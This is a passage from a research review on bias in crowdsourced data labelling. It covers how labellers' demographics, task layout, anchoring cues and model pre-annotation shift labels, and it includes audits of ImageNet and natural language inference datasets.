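In a survey before the conversations, most participants agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with scores spread widely across the scale and averaging 54. Participants who agree that replies should be helpful may still disagree about what is helpful in a particular case.

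PRISM participants wrote their own messages to the models as well as rating the responses, which complicates comparisons between groups. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and found that some traits predicted which topics people raised, although people from varied backgrounds raised every topic. If one group gives lower ratings than another, it may have stricter standards, or it may have asked about subjects that the models handled badly.

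### Tasks where groups barely differ

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, looked for differences between men's and women's labels in four datasets. Workers rated the emotion in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of tweets, and how firmly a writer was committed to a claim. The researchers used permutation tests, which shuffle the workers' genders thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by more than the real ones. Each worker's labels stay together in the shuffle, so the test doesn't treat one person's habits as many independent observations.

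Only the sentiment task showed a significant difference between men and women (p = 0.02). Men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women, who more often chose the neutral and extreme options. Even this result is shaky, because the researchers decided which options to compare after looking at the charts. Men and women also agreed with the other sex's typical answers about as much as with their own sex's.

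The null results vary in strength. The sentiment data came from almost 1,500 workers, but the headline ratings came from only three men and three women. Six people can be split into two groups of three in just 20 ways, so a permutation test had little chance of detecting a difference. The word-similarity result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053), even though the dataset included word pairs chosen because men and women associate them differently.

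Biester and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger differences because they examined hate speech and similar content, which targets particular groups. Other evidence fits this explanation. Goyal and colleagues (2022), who recruited workers by identity, found that LGBTQ workers tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other workers did. Sap and colleagues found their small racial gap on posts about Black people, but found no gap on harmless posts in African American English.

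Labels can differ between groups even when a task has a correct answer, because some people make more mistakes. In POPQUORN's reading test, 459 workers highlighted the answer to a question in a passage and were scored from 0 to 1 on how well the highlighted words matched the reference answer. Workers with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than those with only a high-school education, and workers aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than the youngest. For such a task, the requester wants better readers, so matching the population's reading errors would not improve the data.

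### Differences between groups and within them

A difference between group averages can be statistically beyond doubt and still explain very little about the labels. The total variation in labels is the variation between group averages plus the variation among people within each group. With two groups, the share that lies between them is:

share between groups = p × (1 − p) × gap² ÷ total variance

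Here p is one group's share of the labels, and the gap is the difference between the group averages. In the news site's example, younger workers call 30% of comments offensive and older workers 50%. If each group supplies half of the labels, the variance between groups is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.01. The overall average of these yes-or-no labels is 0.40, so their total variance is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Age therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation. Yet with 1,000 independent labels from each group, the 20-point gap would be about nine times its standard error.

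The shares in real datasets are similar in size. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated them for ten sets of labels, using whatever each dataset recorded about its workers, which for some included attitudes or habits. Six of the ten are below, including a very large toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues (2021).

| Labels | Explained by workers' traits | Explained by differences between texts | Explained by neither |
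|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, POPQUORN | 1.4% | 44% | 55% |
| Offensiveness, POPQUORN | 2.9% | 29% | 68% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3.6% | 29% | 67% |
| Toxicity, Sap and colleagues | 4.5% | 57% | 39% |
| Irony, workers in five countries | 9.1% | 20% | 71% |
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | 10.6% | 24% | 65% |

For comparison, Hu and Collier found that the same kinds of traits explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election. Labels are much less predictable than votes. The last column includes random mistakes, personality, experience and any belief that nobody asked about.

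The 4.5% for the data from Sap and colleagues is for single labels on posts of every type, while the 26% that racist beliefs explained earlier is for averages over five posts of one type, so both figures can be right. Hu and Collier's regression also gives each trait a single effect across all the posts. If conservatism lowers the ratings of racist posts and raises those of other posts, the two effects partly cancel, so 4.5% probably understates how much attitudes matter.

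A difference between groups can cause a sizeable population bias even when it explains little of the variation in labels. With two groups, the bias is the gap between them multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the pool and its share of the target population. In the news site's example, the gap that explains 4% of the variation shifts the result by six points when younger people do 80% of the labelling instead of 50%. A gap of only five points would explain about a quarter of one percent of the variation, but if younger workers did all the labelling, the measured rate would still be 2.5 points too low, or 25,000 labels in a million.

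Small groups have little effect on such an average, even when their views differ greatly from the rest. If a target population is 13% Black and otherwise White, the POPQUORN gap of 0.29 points between Black and White workers means that leaving out every Black worker would lower the average rating by about 0.04 points on the five-point scale. The effect on a single item can be much larger. If the percentages for the lynching conversation are typical of each group, most Black workers would call it unsafe and most White workers would not.

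### Predicting one worker's label

The ecological fallacy is inferring a person's answer from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much such inferences help. Using 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 workers from Kumar and colleagues' data, they trained a model to predict each worker's labels on new comments. The model had a separate component for each worker, trained on that worker's earlier labels. The researchers then added components shared by workers of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

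The added components did not significantly improve the predictions. As a control, the researchers shuffled the workers among the groups at random, and the model performed just as well. For women, its score out of 100 was 62.2 with no group information, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. But the model already had examples of each worker's own labels, so the result leaves open whether demographics would help predict the labels of a worker who has not labelled anything yet.

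In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 147,297 labels from 2,614 American workers. The five tasks covered offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety, sentiment and intimacy, and three of the datasets were parts of POPQUORN and DICES. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict labels from the text alone, from the text plus the worker's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for the worker.

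When the model had seen other labels by the same workers, the four traits helped a little and the identification number helped much more. For new workers, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. A further test explained the difference by showing that the traits had helped with known workers mainly when a worker's combination of traits was unique in the data, so that "Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" identified a single person. Combinations that many workers shared gave no consistent gain.

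These results are a strong reason not to guess what a particular older woman will say about a particular comment, but a much weaker reason not to balance a pool. In the news site's example, the best guess for a younger worker is "not offensive", and for an older worker either answer is an equally good guess. Knowing a worker's age would therefore not improve the guesses, even though a pool in which 80% of workers are younger makes the measured rate six points too low. Orlikowski and colleagues scored predictions of individual labels, and such a score can miss a shift in a group's average.

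### Language models as labellers

Requesters increasingly use language models to produce labels, so it matters whose judgements the models match. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) measures how often labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash match those of individual workers. The models produced 75,223 labels for texts from four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness.

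The models did not agree much more with one demographic group than with another. The estimated probability that a model agreed with members of a given group was always between 0.46 and 0.55. The models matched White workers slightly more often on the two POPQUORN tasks and slightly less often on one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the workers about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model would disagree with one of them.

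The finding covers three models, all since superseded, and a narrow set of comparisons. Brown and colleagues compared two groups each for gender, race and education, and did not test age. Their "non-white" category combines groups whose ratings can differ in opposite directions. In the POPQUORN offensiveness data, Black workers' ratings were 0.18 points higher than Asian workers' ratings, and Hispanic workers' ratings were 0.41 points lower. A model could therefore match one group well and another badly without the combined figure showing any bias.

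Mehrotra and colleagues found that age mattered when they tested eight models, most of them newer, on samples of the POPQUORN ratings. They compared group averages instead of counting matches with individuals. On politeness, GPT-5.2, given a few examples, missed the average rating by 7.5 percentage points across three age groups, but by 16.3 points for workers aged 50 and over. On offensiveness, it missed the older group's average by more than 24 points under each of three prompting methods, one of which told it to answer as a person with particular demographics. A requester who replaces human workers with such a model may therefore reintroduce an age bias that a balanced pool had removed. The study used only 1,000 ratings for each task, so the older group's average is uncertain.

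### Limits of these comparisons

Researchers cannot assign age, race or education at random, so a difference between groups does not show what caused it. Pei and Jurgens suggest that educated workers find emails less polite because people of higher status expect more deference, but income, occupation or experience with office email could produce the same result. The cause may not matter to a requester who only wants the pool's average to match the target's, unless the gap comes from something other than education, such as politics. Balancing the pool by education would then correct the labels only to the extent that education and politics are correlated.

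The people who take labelling jobs may also be unusual members of their groups. A 62-year-old who rates Reddit comments on Prolific probably spends more time online than most people of that age. The age gap in POPQUORN could therefore be larger or smaller among the public, and we can't tell which from the dataset. Quality checks narrow the sample further. In the 350-conversation part of DICES, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. If careless and careful men judge safety differently, the checks improved the data but also changed which men represented the rest.

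Dividing workers by several traits at once leaves very few people in each group. The 104 workers in DICES fall into three age groups and five ethnic groups, so dividing them by both traits gives 15 groups of about seven people on average. Homan and colleagues report that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous workers, but there were only ten of them. Multilevel models reduce the risk of reading too much into results for such small groups by pulling their estimates towards the overall average, but those estimates still rely on data from very few people.

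Most of this evidence comes from Americans judging English text. Other kinds of data have had less attention. According to *MOS-Bias* (2026), earlier work on speech quality ratings considered listeners' expertise and language background but overlooked their gender.

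## Randomised experiments on how a task is presented

A requester cannot assign workers an age or a set of political views, but can decide at random which worker sees which version of a task. Random assignment makes the groups seeing each version alike on average in age, politics, how carefully they work and everything else. If the groups then label the same items differently by more than chance would produce, the version of the task caused the difference. Strictly, this conclusion applies only to the items, workers and versions in the experiment.

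### Screen layout and question order

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 American workers on Prolific to five groups and gave each group the same 3,000 English tweets. Each worker judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, and three workers in each group judged each tweet. All the groups read the same definitions and examples, and only the arrangement of the questions differed.

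| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

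Changing the task's layout shifted the share of tweets labelled offensive by up to 7.4 percentage points and the share labelled hate speech by up to 6.7. These shifts are about as large as the six-point error that the news site's lopsided pool caused in the invented example.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. They offer two explanations for the low figures. Workers may tick one box and move on, which survey researchers call satisficing. Or seeing the two categories side by side may make the difference between them look larger, so that a hateful tweet no longer seems merely offensive. Either effect would mainly reduce the "offensive" labels, which did fall more. The researchers regret not including a sixth group with the order of the options reversed, which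 they would have needed to separate the two explanations.

Question order also affected the labels. When workers went through all their tweets twice, they called 59.0% offensive if that question came first and 54.4% if it came second, perhaps because they were tired or bored by then. With two screens per tweet, the order changed the hate speech figure by only 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report this gap as highly significant, but it is only about twice what chance would typically produce if all 9,000 labels in each group were independent. Each worker supplied up to 50 of them, so the labels are not independent and the gap is doubtful. Order had a larger effect in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise. Workers labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. But they did not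 label more tweets as offensive when that question came first, so the first question does not always get more yeses.

The effects of wording have been studied for longer in surveys than in labelling. People answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Such changes affect answers to questions about opinions more than answers to questions about facts, so tasks that ask workers to judge offensiveness are vulnerable to them.

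To test whether layout affected trained models, Kern and colleagues trained the language model BERT separately on each group's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on tweets with and without the label. Against test labels from all five groups, the models trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2% for offensive language, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. The models did not do best on test labels from their own layout, as they should have if each had learned patterns specific to that layout. The layout of the test labels did clearly affect the scores, so a developer who tests on labels from a single layout gets a score that depends partly on that layout.

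Kern and colleagues could not say which of the five layouts was best, and they suggest using several in the same job. If the workers were split equally among the five, they would call about 56% of the tweets offensive. That average depends less on any one design decision, but it is not necessarily correct.

### Neighbouring items

The other items a worker sees are also part of the presentation. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a contrast effect: after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise. This is one worker's anecdote, but the paper cites studies that found order effects in ratings of emotional intensity and product reviews, and in labels for hate speech and offensive language (Beck and colleagues, 2024).

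The creators had shuffled the texts separately for each worker. This keeps any text from always following a very subjective one, so the contrast effect becomes random error, which averages out over enough labels. But shuffling can't remove the influence of the collection as a whole. If the news site's workers see only comments that readers have reported, a mildly rude one will look tame wherever it appears in the sequence.

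Many requesters also put several items on one page to avoid repeating the instructions. Zhuang and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, point out that a worker's judgement of one item can depend on the others in the batch, although researchers usually treat the labels as independent. Zhuang and Young, in *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, confirmed this effect and used it to choose items whose labels would most improve a classifier.

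If three workers see the same ten comments in the same batch, the surrounding comments bias all three workers' labels in the same direction, and a majority vote preserves the error. The errors are more likely to cancel when each worker sees a comment among different neighbours. Task assignment can therefore address this kind of presentation bias directly, because choosing which items a worker gets also determines what surrounds each item.

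### Misleading cues

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) tested cues unrelated to the right answer. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether a document was relevant to a search topic, and Eickhoff compared their answers with expert judgements from the American standards agency NIST. In the main experiment, three workers judged each of 4,500 topic-document pairs under each of five designs.

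| What the workers saw | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Topic, title and text | 79% |
| The same, plus three uninformative facts, about half marked "unknown" | 70% |
| The uninformative facts first, then the title and text | 63% |
| The votes of earlier workers | 69% |
| Three documents to rank, one of them a decoy | 71% |

The three facts were the document's age, its length and a random number with the meaningless name "k-Index". In smaller tests on 300 pairs, workers called 58% of documents relevant without the facts and 59% with all of them filled in, but only 44% when the facts were shown as "unknown". Marking information as missing seems to make people doubt the document, even when the information would have been useless.

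The largest loss came from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first impression. Workers first guessed a document's relevance from the three facts alone, and 49% of these guesses were right. They then saw the title and text and could change their answers, and accuracy rose to 67%. Workers who saw everything at once reached 81%. Accuracy was just as high when the text came first and the facts second, so the early guess caused the loss. The 67% would be expected if workers kept their first guess about 44% of the time and otherwise judged as accurately as workers who saw everything at once (0.44 × 49% + 0.56 × 81% ≈ 67%).

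To test whether workers follow a crowd, Eickhoff showed them invented tallies of earlier votes. The more "relevant" votes a tally contained, the more likely workers were to agree, whether or not that was correct. Real tallies also reduced accuracy, from 80% to 76%, because workers copied early mistakes. A requester who shows such tallies therefore gets fewer independent opinions than they pay for.

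Of these experiments, the decoy test is the closest to rating chatbot answers. Workers ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. They ranked a particular irrelevant document first 12% of the time when the third document was unrelated, and 35% of the time when the third was a decoy, a similar but worse version of that irrelevant document. This is probably because being clearly better than the decoy gives people a reason to favour the document. In the PRISM dataset, where people rated up to four model replies at once, two similar replies of unequal quality could have the same effect, although rating replies on a slider is a different task from ranking documents.

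With only two answers there is no decoy, but position can still matter. As a hypothetical example, suppose workers who read both answers prefer answer A 70% of the time, but in a fifth of comparisons workers choose the left-hand answer without reading either. A then wins 76% of comparisons if it is always on the left and 56% if it is always on the right. Shuffling the sides removes the advantage of either position, but A then wins 66% of comparisons instead of 70%, so the two answers still look closer in quality than they are.

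Eickhoff also combined the labels from his four misleading designs by majority vote. The combined labels agreed with the experts 69% of the time, about the same as the average for the four designs. Using several versions of a task, as Kern and colleagues suggest, does little to improve the labels if every version is flawed.

The errors carried over to search engines trained on the labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, one type of ranking model scored 0.32 on news articles when trained on labels from the neutral design and 0.21 when trained on anchored labels. A standard keyword formula that needs no labels scored 0.25.

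Eickhoff built these designs to mislead workers, and few requesters would demand a guess based on a random number, so the bias in ordinary tasks is probably smaller. For some comparisons he used separate groups but doesn't say whether he assigned workers to them at random, so his evidence is somewhat weaker than that of Kern and colleagues.

### Checking a model's suggestions

Pre-annotation gives workers both an anchor and a shortcut, since accepting the model's label is usually the quickest way to finish. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how workers handle this in an experiment with 2,784 Americans on Prolific. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors.

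They varied three things at random, which gave eight groups:

- Workers who rejected a suggestion either had to enter the correct value or could simply move on.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, on which every worker saw the same four wrong and three correct suggestions. How often workers accepted a wrong suggestion depended mainly on the type of error. They accepted 18% of those with a garbled number, about 23% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, and 69% of those where seeing the error required applying the definitions in the instructions. The unweighted average across the four kinds of error is about a third.

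Majority voting would widen the gap between the acceptance rates for easy and hard errors. If three workers checked each suggestion independently, a majority would accept a garbled number only about 9% of the time, but an error of definition about 77% of the time. Agreement between workers is then a poor sign of quality, because they may all have accepted the same mistake. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, who found that errors are more systematic with pre-annotation than without it.

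Workers who had to enter a correct value rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more of the errors, presumably because rejection now cost effort, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Overall they were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, though the difference was not clear in a regression that allowed for other factors. The balance depends on how good the model is:

accuracy = share of suggestions that are right × rate at which workers leave them alone + share that are wrong × rate at which workers catch them

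More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so the model was far worse than any a requester would want to use. With a model that is right nine times in ten, avoiding false alarms would matter much more, and extra effort for each correction might improve the data. Beck and colleagues suggest another solution, a form of task assignment in which some workers only flag errors and others correct them, so that nobody saves effort by accepting a suggestion.

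The other two manipulations had almost no effect. Workers who had just seen three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors than workers who had seen three correct ones. The bonus didn't improve accuracy either, perhaps because it was small and hard to win, or because workers were already trying.

Attitudes towards AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more negative views caught more of the errors and, although they also rejected more correct suggestions, were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Older workers also missed fewer errors than those under 35. Workers who had not taken the survey did about as well as the AI enthusiasts.

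The experiment didn't assign these attitudes at random, so scepticism may not be the cause. Sceptics might also read more carefully, for example. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much harm the suggestions did. The 69% figure probably reflects the difficulty of the task as well as trust in the AI. On one table, 79% of workers rejected a correct suggestion that only someone who knew the emissions rules could recognise as correct, so they were clearly not deferring to the AI there.

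*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), by Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, compares labelling the grammar of sentences from scratch with starting from a program's output, which is called pre-annotation. Each pair of annotators worked both ways, but nobody labelled the same text twice. Beck and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that pre-annotation saves time, but say that its effects on quality remain underexplored.

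### Judging who will reoffend

Requesters can use gold tasks to detect a presentation that lowers accuracy, but Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, found an effect that gold tasks would miss. American workers on Mechanical Turk read short profiles of real criminal defendants, including their race, age, charge and number of earlier charges, and estimated the chance that each would reoffend within two years. The researchers counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of reoffending.

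Each worker did one of seven versions of the task, assigned at random. In the simplest, workers gave a single estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. In three others, they reconsidered their first estimate by looking for evidence against it, by judging the same defendant with the race switched, or by spending at least 15 more seconds on the case. In two more, they could revise their estimate after seeing what most earlier participants or a statistical model had predicted. In the last, they learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended.

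Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions, either among 949 workers who saw a balanced set of defendants (p = 0.181) or among 910 who saw a set in which Black defendants had reoffended more often (p = 0.086). Strictness, the share of defendants workers expected to reoffend, differed significantly in both experiments (p < 0.001). Workers who saw earlier participants' predictions were the strictest. In the balanced experiment, workers who saw the model's predictions were significantly more lenient than workers given the plain task. The difference in strictness between the two groups that saw predictions was a little over half a standard deviation.

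Duan and colleagues think that workers moved towards whatever feedback they saw. The earlier participants had been stricter than the average worker on the plain task, and the model was more lenient. Accuracy can stay the same while this happens. Suppose half of the defendants reoffend, and workers predict reoffending for a share h of those who do and a share f of those who don't. Then:

accuracy = 0.5 + (h − f) ÷ 2  
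strictness = (h + f) ÷ 2

If feedback raises h and f by ten points each, strictness rises by ten points but accuracy does not change, because the increase in false accusations offsets the decrease in missed reoffenders. A requester who compared only the versions' accuracy would consider them equivalent, although they lead to different treatment of the defendants.

Overall, the versions made no clear difference to how equally workers treated Black and White defendants. They did make a difference in a small set of cases on which Black and White participants in earlier research had disagreed strongly. In those cases, the version with predictions from a model the researchers had built to have similar false-alarm rates for both races produced smaller racial gaps than several other versions. Asking workers to imagine the defendant with the opposite race did not produce this improvement.

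### Workers' opinions and a checklist for requesters

A worker's own opinions can also affect a label when the task doesn't ask for them, such as when it asks whether an article supports or opposes zoos. This is confirmation bias if workers read their own views into the text. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) studied it in judgements of statements on debated topics. According to later researchers, Hube and colleagues found that workers' existing attitudes affected their answers, and also looked at ways to reduce this by making workers aware of the bias.

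Such a reminder makes sense only if the requester does not want the worker's opinion. When the task is to say whether a comment is offensive, that opinion may be what the label is meant to record. Some requesters encourage workers to give their own views, and workers in *Activating the Annotator* (2026) gave higher harm ratings when the task drew on their lived experience. Randomisation can show that each instruction changes the labels, but unless the task has a true answer, as the emissions tables did, the requester still has to decide which labels to call biased.

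In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues give requesters 12 questions to ask before publishing a task, adapted from a checklist for business decisions. Some are about what the screen shows, such as whether it reveals other people's answers, whether anything irrelevant stands out, and whether an early item could become a reference point. Others are about workers' beliefs, such as whether a topic invites stereotypes. A few are about who takes part. If workers fear they won't be paid fairly, for example, some will avoid the task or give up early, which can skew the pool of workers.

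The checklist identifies risks but does not show whether they affected the data. Draws and colleagues applied it to 27 crowdsourcing papers and judged that anchoring could have occurred in 81% of them. Only eight papers discussed any of the biases. Draws and colleagues advise requesters who suspect a bias to test for it by collecting extra information (such as workers' own opinions), change the task, or at least document the problem.

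Their evidence that this improves data comes from one case. In a pilot, 109 workers rated how strongly 643 search results supported or opposed zoos or social networking sites. The workers agreed poorly, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their ratings correlated with their own opinions (0.27), and each worker's first rating correlated with the average of their later ones (0.31). Draws and colleagues took these correlations as signs of confirmation bias and anchoring. In a second round, agreement rose to 0.79 and both correlations were close to zero.

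This was a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers changed more than the workers' awareness or the screen. They also removed ambiguous search results, admitted only workers with better records, opened the task to more countries and went from two topics to nine. Removing ambiguous items would raise agreement by itself, and it would be a bad solution for the news site, whose filter has to deal with ambiguous comments. The second round had only 56 workers, too few to rule out a correlation of nearly 0.3. The pilot's evidence of anchoring is also open to doubt, because a worker who generally gives high ratings will tend to give them to both the first item and the later ones. The case shows that the checklist can prompt useful checks, but a requester would need to randomise its use to find out whether it improves labels.

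### Whether all workers shift alike

A requester could in principle reduce presentation bias by sending the task to workers who are less affected by it, but this cannot work if the presentation shifts every worker's answers by the same amount. Beck and colleagues' finding about AI sceptics suggests that some workers are less affected. Kern and colleagues recorded their workers' demographics but left the question of who was most sensitive to layout for later work.

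Duan and colleagues used a short test of whether people think twice before giving an intuitive but wrong answer to split their workers into two groups. In the balanced experiment, the task's design changed the strictness of the reflective workers (p < 0.001), whom one might expect to be harder to influence, but had no detectable effect on the others (p = 0.688). Perhaps the others paid less attention to the feedback. However, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. In the other experiment, design affected the strictness of both groups.

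Reflective workers were also more accurate, so a requester who selects for accuracy might end up with people who are more easily swayed by the task's design. In the racially divisive cases on the plain task, reflective workers predicted a reoffending rate about 25 points higher for Black defendants than for White ones, compared with a gap of 5 points among the other workers.

Choosing workers who resist presentation effects can also create population bias. In the earlier example, the loaded question raises the younger workers' figure by ten points and doesn't change the older workers' figure. With a balanced pool, the news site would measure 45% against a target of 40%. If it recruited only older workers, it would remove the presentation bias but measure 50%.

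## Audits of finished datasets

The experiments in the last section had to be planned before any labels existed, but people who use a dataset usually get it after it is finished. To check whether the workers or the task interface distorted the data, they can search the files for patterns that suggest distortion or pay new workers to re-examine the items.

### ImageNet's yes-or-no question

ImageNet, the best-studied case, is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes that was the standard test of image recognition for about a decade. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains how its creators labelled the photographs. They searched the web for a class such as "whippet" and used the search term as the proposed label. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw a grid of the results and ticked every image that contained a whippet.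 The creators told them to ignore other objects and never asked them what a photograph showed. The workers also did not know the other 999 classes. The creators kept the images that a large enough majority had ticked.

This design makes it hard for workers to correct a bad search result, because someone who has never heard of the other dog breeds in the collection will probably tick a similar-looking dog. Tsipras and colleagues tested the design on 10,000 of the images by asking new workers the same yes-or-no question about several plausible labels, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. When workers saw the candidate labels side by side and had to choose one for the main object, they settled on far fewer labels. Much of the confusion therefore came from the presentation rather than the workers' lack of expertise.

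Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, also showed workers several labels at once. The workers changed one "quill" label to "feather boa" and one "passenger car" label to "school bus". Beyer and colleagues then used the new labels to check whether models had learned the dataset's quirks. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, keyboard and desk, which have their own classes. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

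Beyer and colleagues conclude that the models exploit biases in the labelling procedure, but the workers need not be the source of those biases. Since the search term fixed the label, a model may recognise the kind of photograph that a search for "desktop computer" returns, which is an error in how the items were selected. The model may instead name the most prominent object, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Tsipras and colleagues found that models often gave the official label even when most workers thought another object was the main one.

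These audits required the images, a description of the original task and money for new labels. Because they didn't rely on information about the original workers, they can't show whether a different pool of workers would have ticked different images.

### The rebuilt test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images. They took candidates from the photo site Flickr and showed workers grids of 48 images. For each image they calculated the selection frequency, the share of workers (at least ten per image) who ticked it. They also mixed original ImageNet images into the grids to match the new set to the old one on this measure.

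Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less. This is evidence that developers had not tuned their models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in labelling caused the drop. To see how much these could matter, they drew three test sets from the same candidate images, using the workers' ticks differently each time.

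| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. Even so, the choice of rule moved accuracy by 14 points.

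Although the original images had a similar frequency in the same grids (0.71), *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matched set was harder, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable an image is. As an invented example, suppose 90% of all workers would tick an easy image and 50% would tick a hard one. ImageNet has already been filtered, so 80% of its images are easy, compared with 20% of the raw Flickr candidates. Among images that exactly eight of ten workers ticked, about 95% of those from ImageNet are easy, but only 52% of those from Flickr are. The other Flickr images are hard ones that got eight ticks by chance. Matching on this score therefore replaces some easy images with hard ones.

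In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show how this depends on the number of workers per image, n:

share of the rebuilt set that resembles the unfiltered candidates = c ÷ (n + c)

The constant c is larger when the candidates are more alike. If c is 4, the share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The original images averaged a selection frequency of 85.2% and the rebuilt set 80.7%, so the rebuilt set was harder after all. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

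Random error in labels averages out when a requester only counts the labels, but not when the requester uses them to choose items. The error can then create a gap between an old dataset and a new one, which auditors can easily mistake for an effect of the models or the workers.

The selection frequency of the original images rose from 71% to 85% between the two studies, although the task interface was the same. Engstrom and colleagues had screened their workers more strictly and changed the mix of images in each grid. They argue that these changes affected old and new images alike, and a reanalysis of the first study's raw data supports their account of the drop. But the 14-point rise shows how much such a measure can depend on the worker pool, the neighbouring items, or both.

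### Clues in text that workers wrote

Datasets of written text allow a cheaper kind of audit. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes how researchers built two popular datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), by showing workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

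In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have been right about a third of the time. It was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI because the workers' wording gave clues to the label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the worker's contradiction said she was "not taking money" for them, and the neutral sentence said she sold them to help provide for her family. Negation and added purposes are quick ways to produce the required kind of sentence. Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten inference datasets, and in six of them a hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label.

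Anyone can run this test, since it needs only the text and the labels, but it doesn't show what caused the clues. Gururangan and colleagues suspected the way the task was framed, which would make the clues a presentation bias. A few prolific writers with fixed habits could produce similar clues.

Worker identifiers help to tell these apart. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) used them to audit three language datasets. Models did better when the input included the writer's identifier, and they could recognise the most productive writers from their text. They often did worse on text by people who had written none of the training data. Splitting such a dataset at random puts the same writers in the training and test sets, which inflates the model's score.

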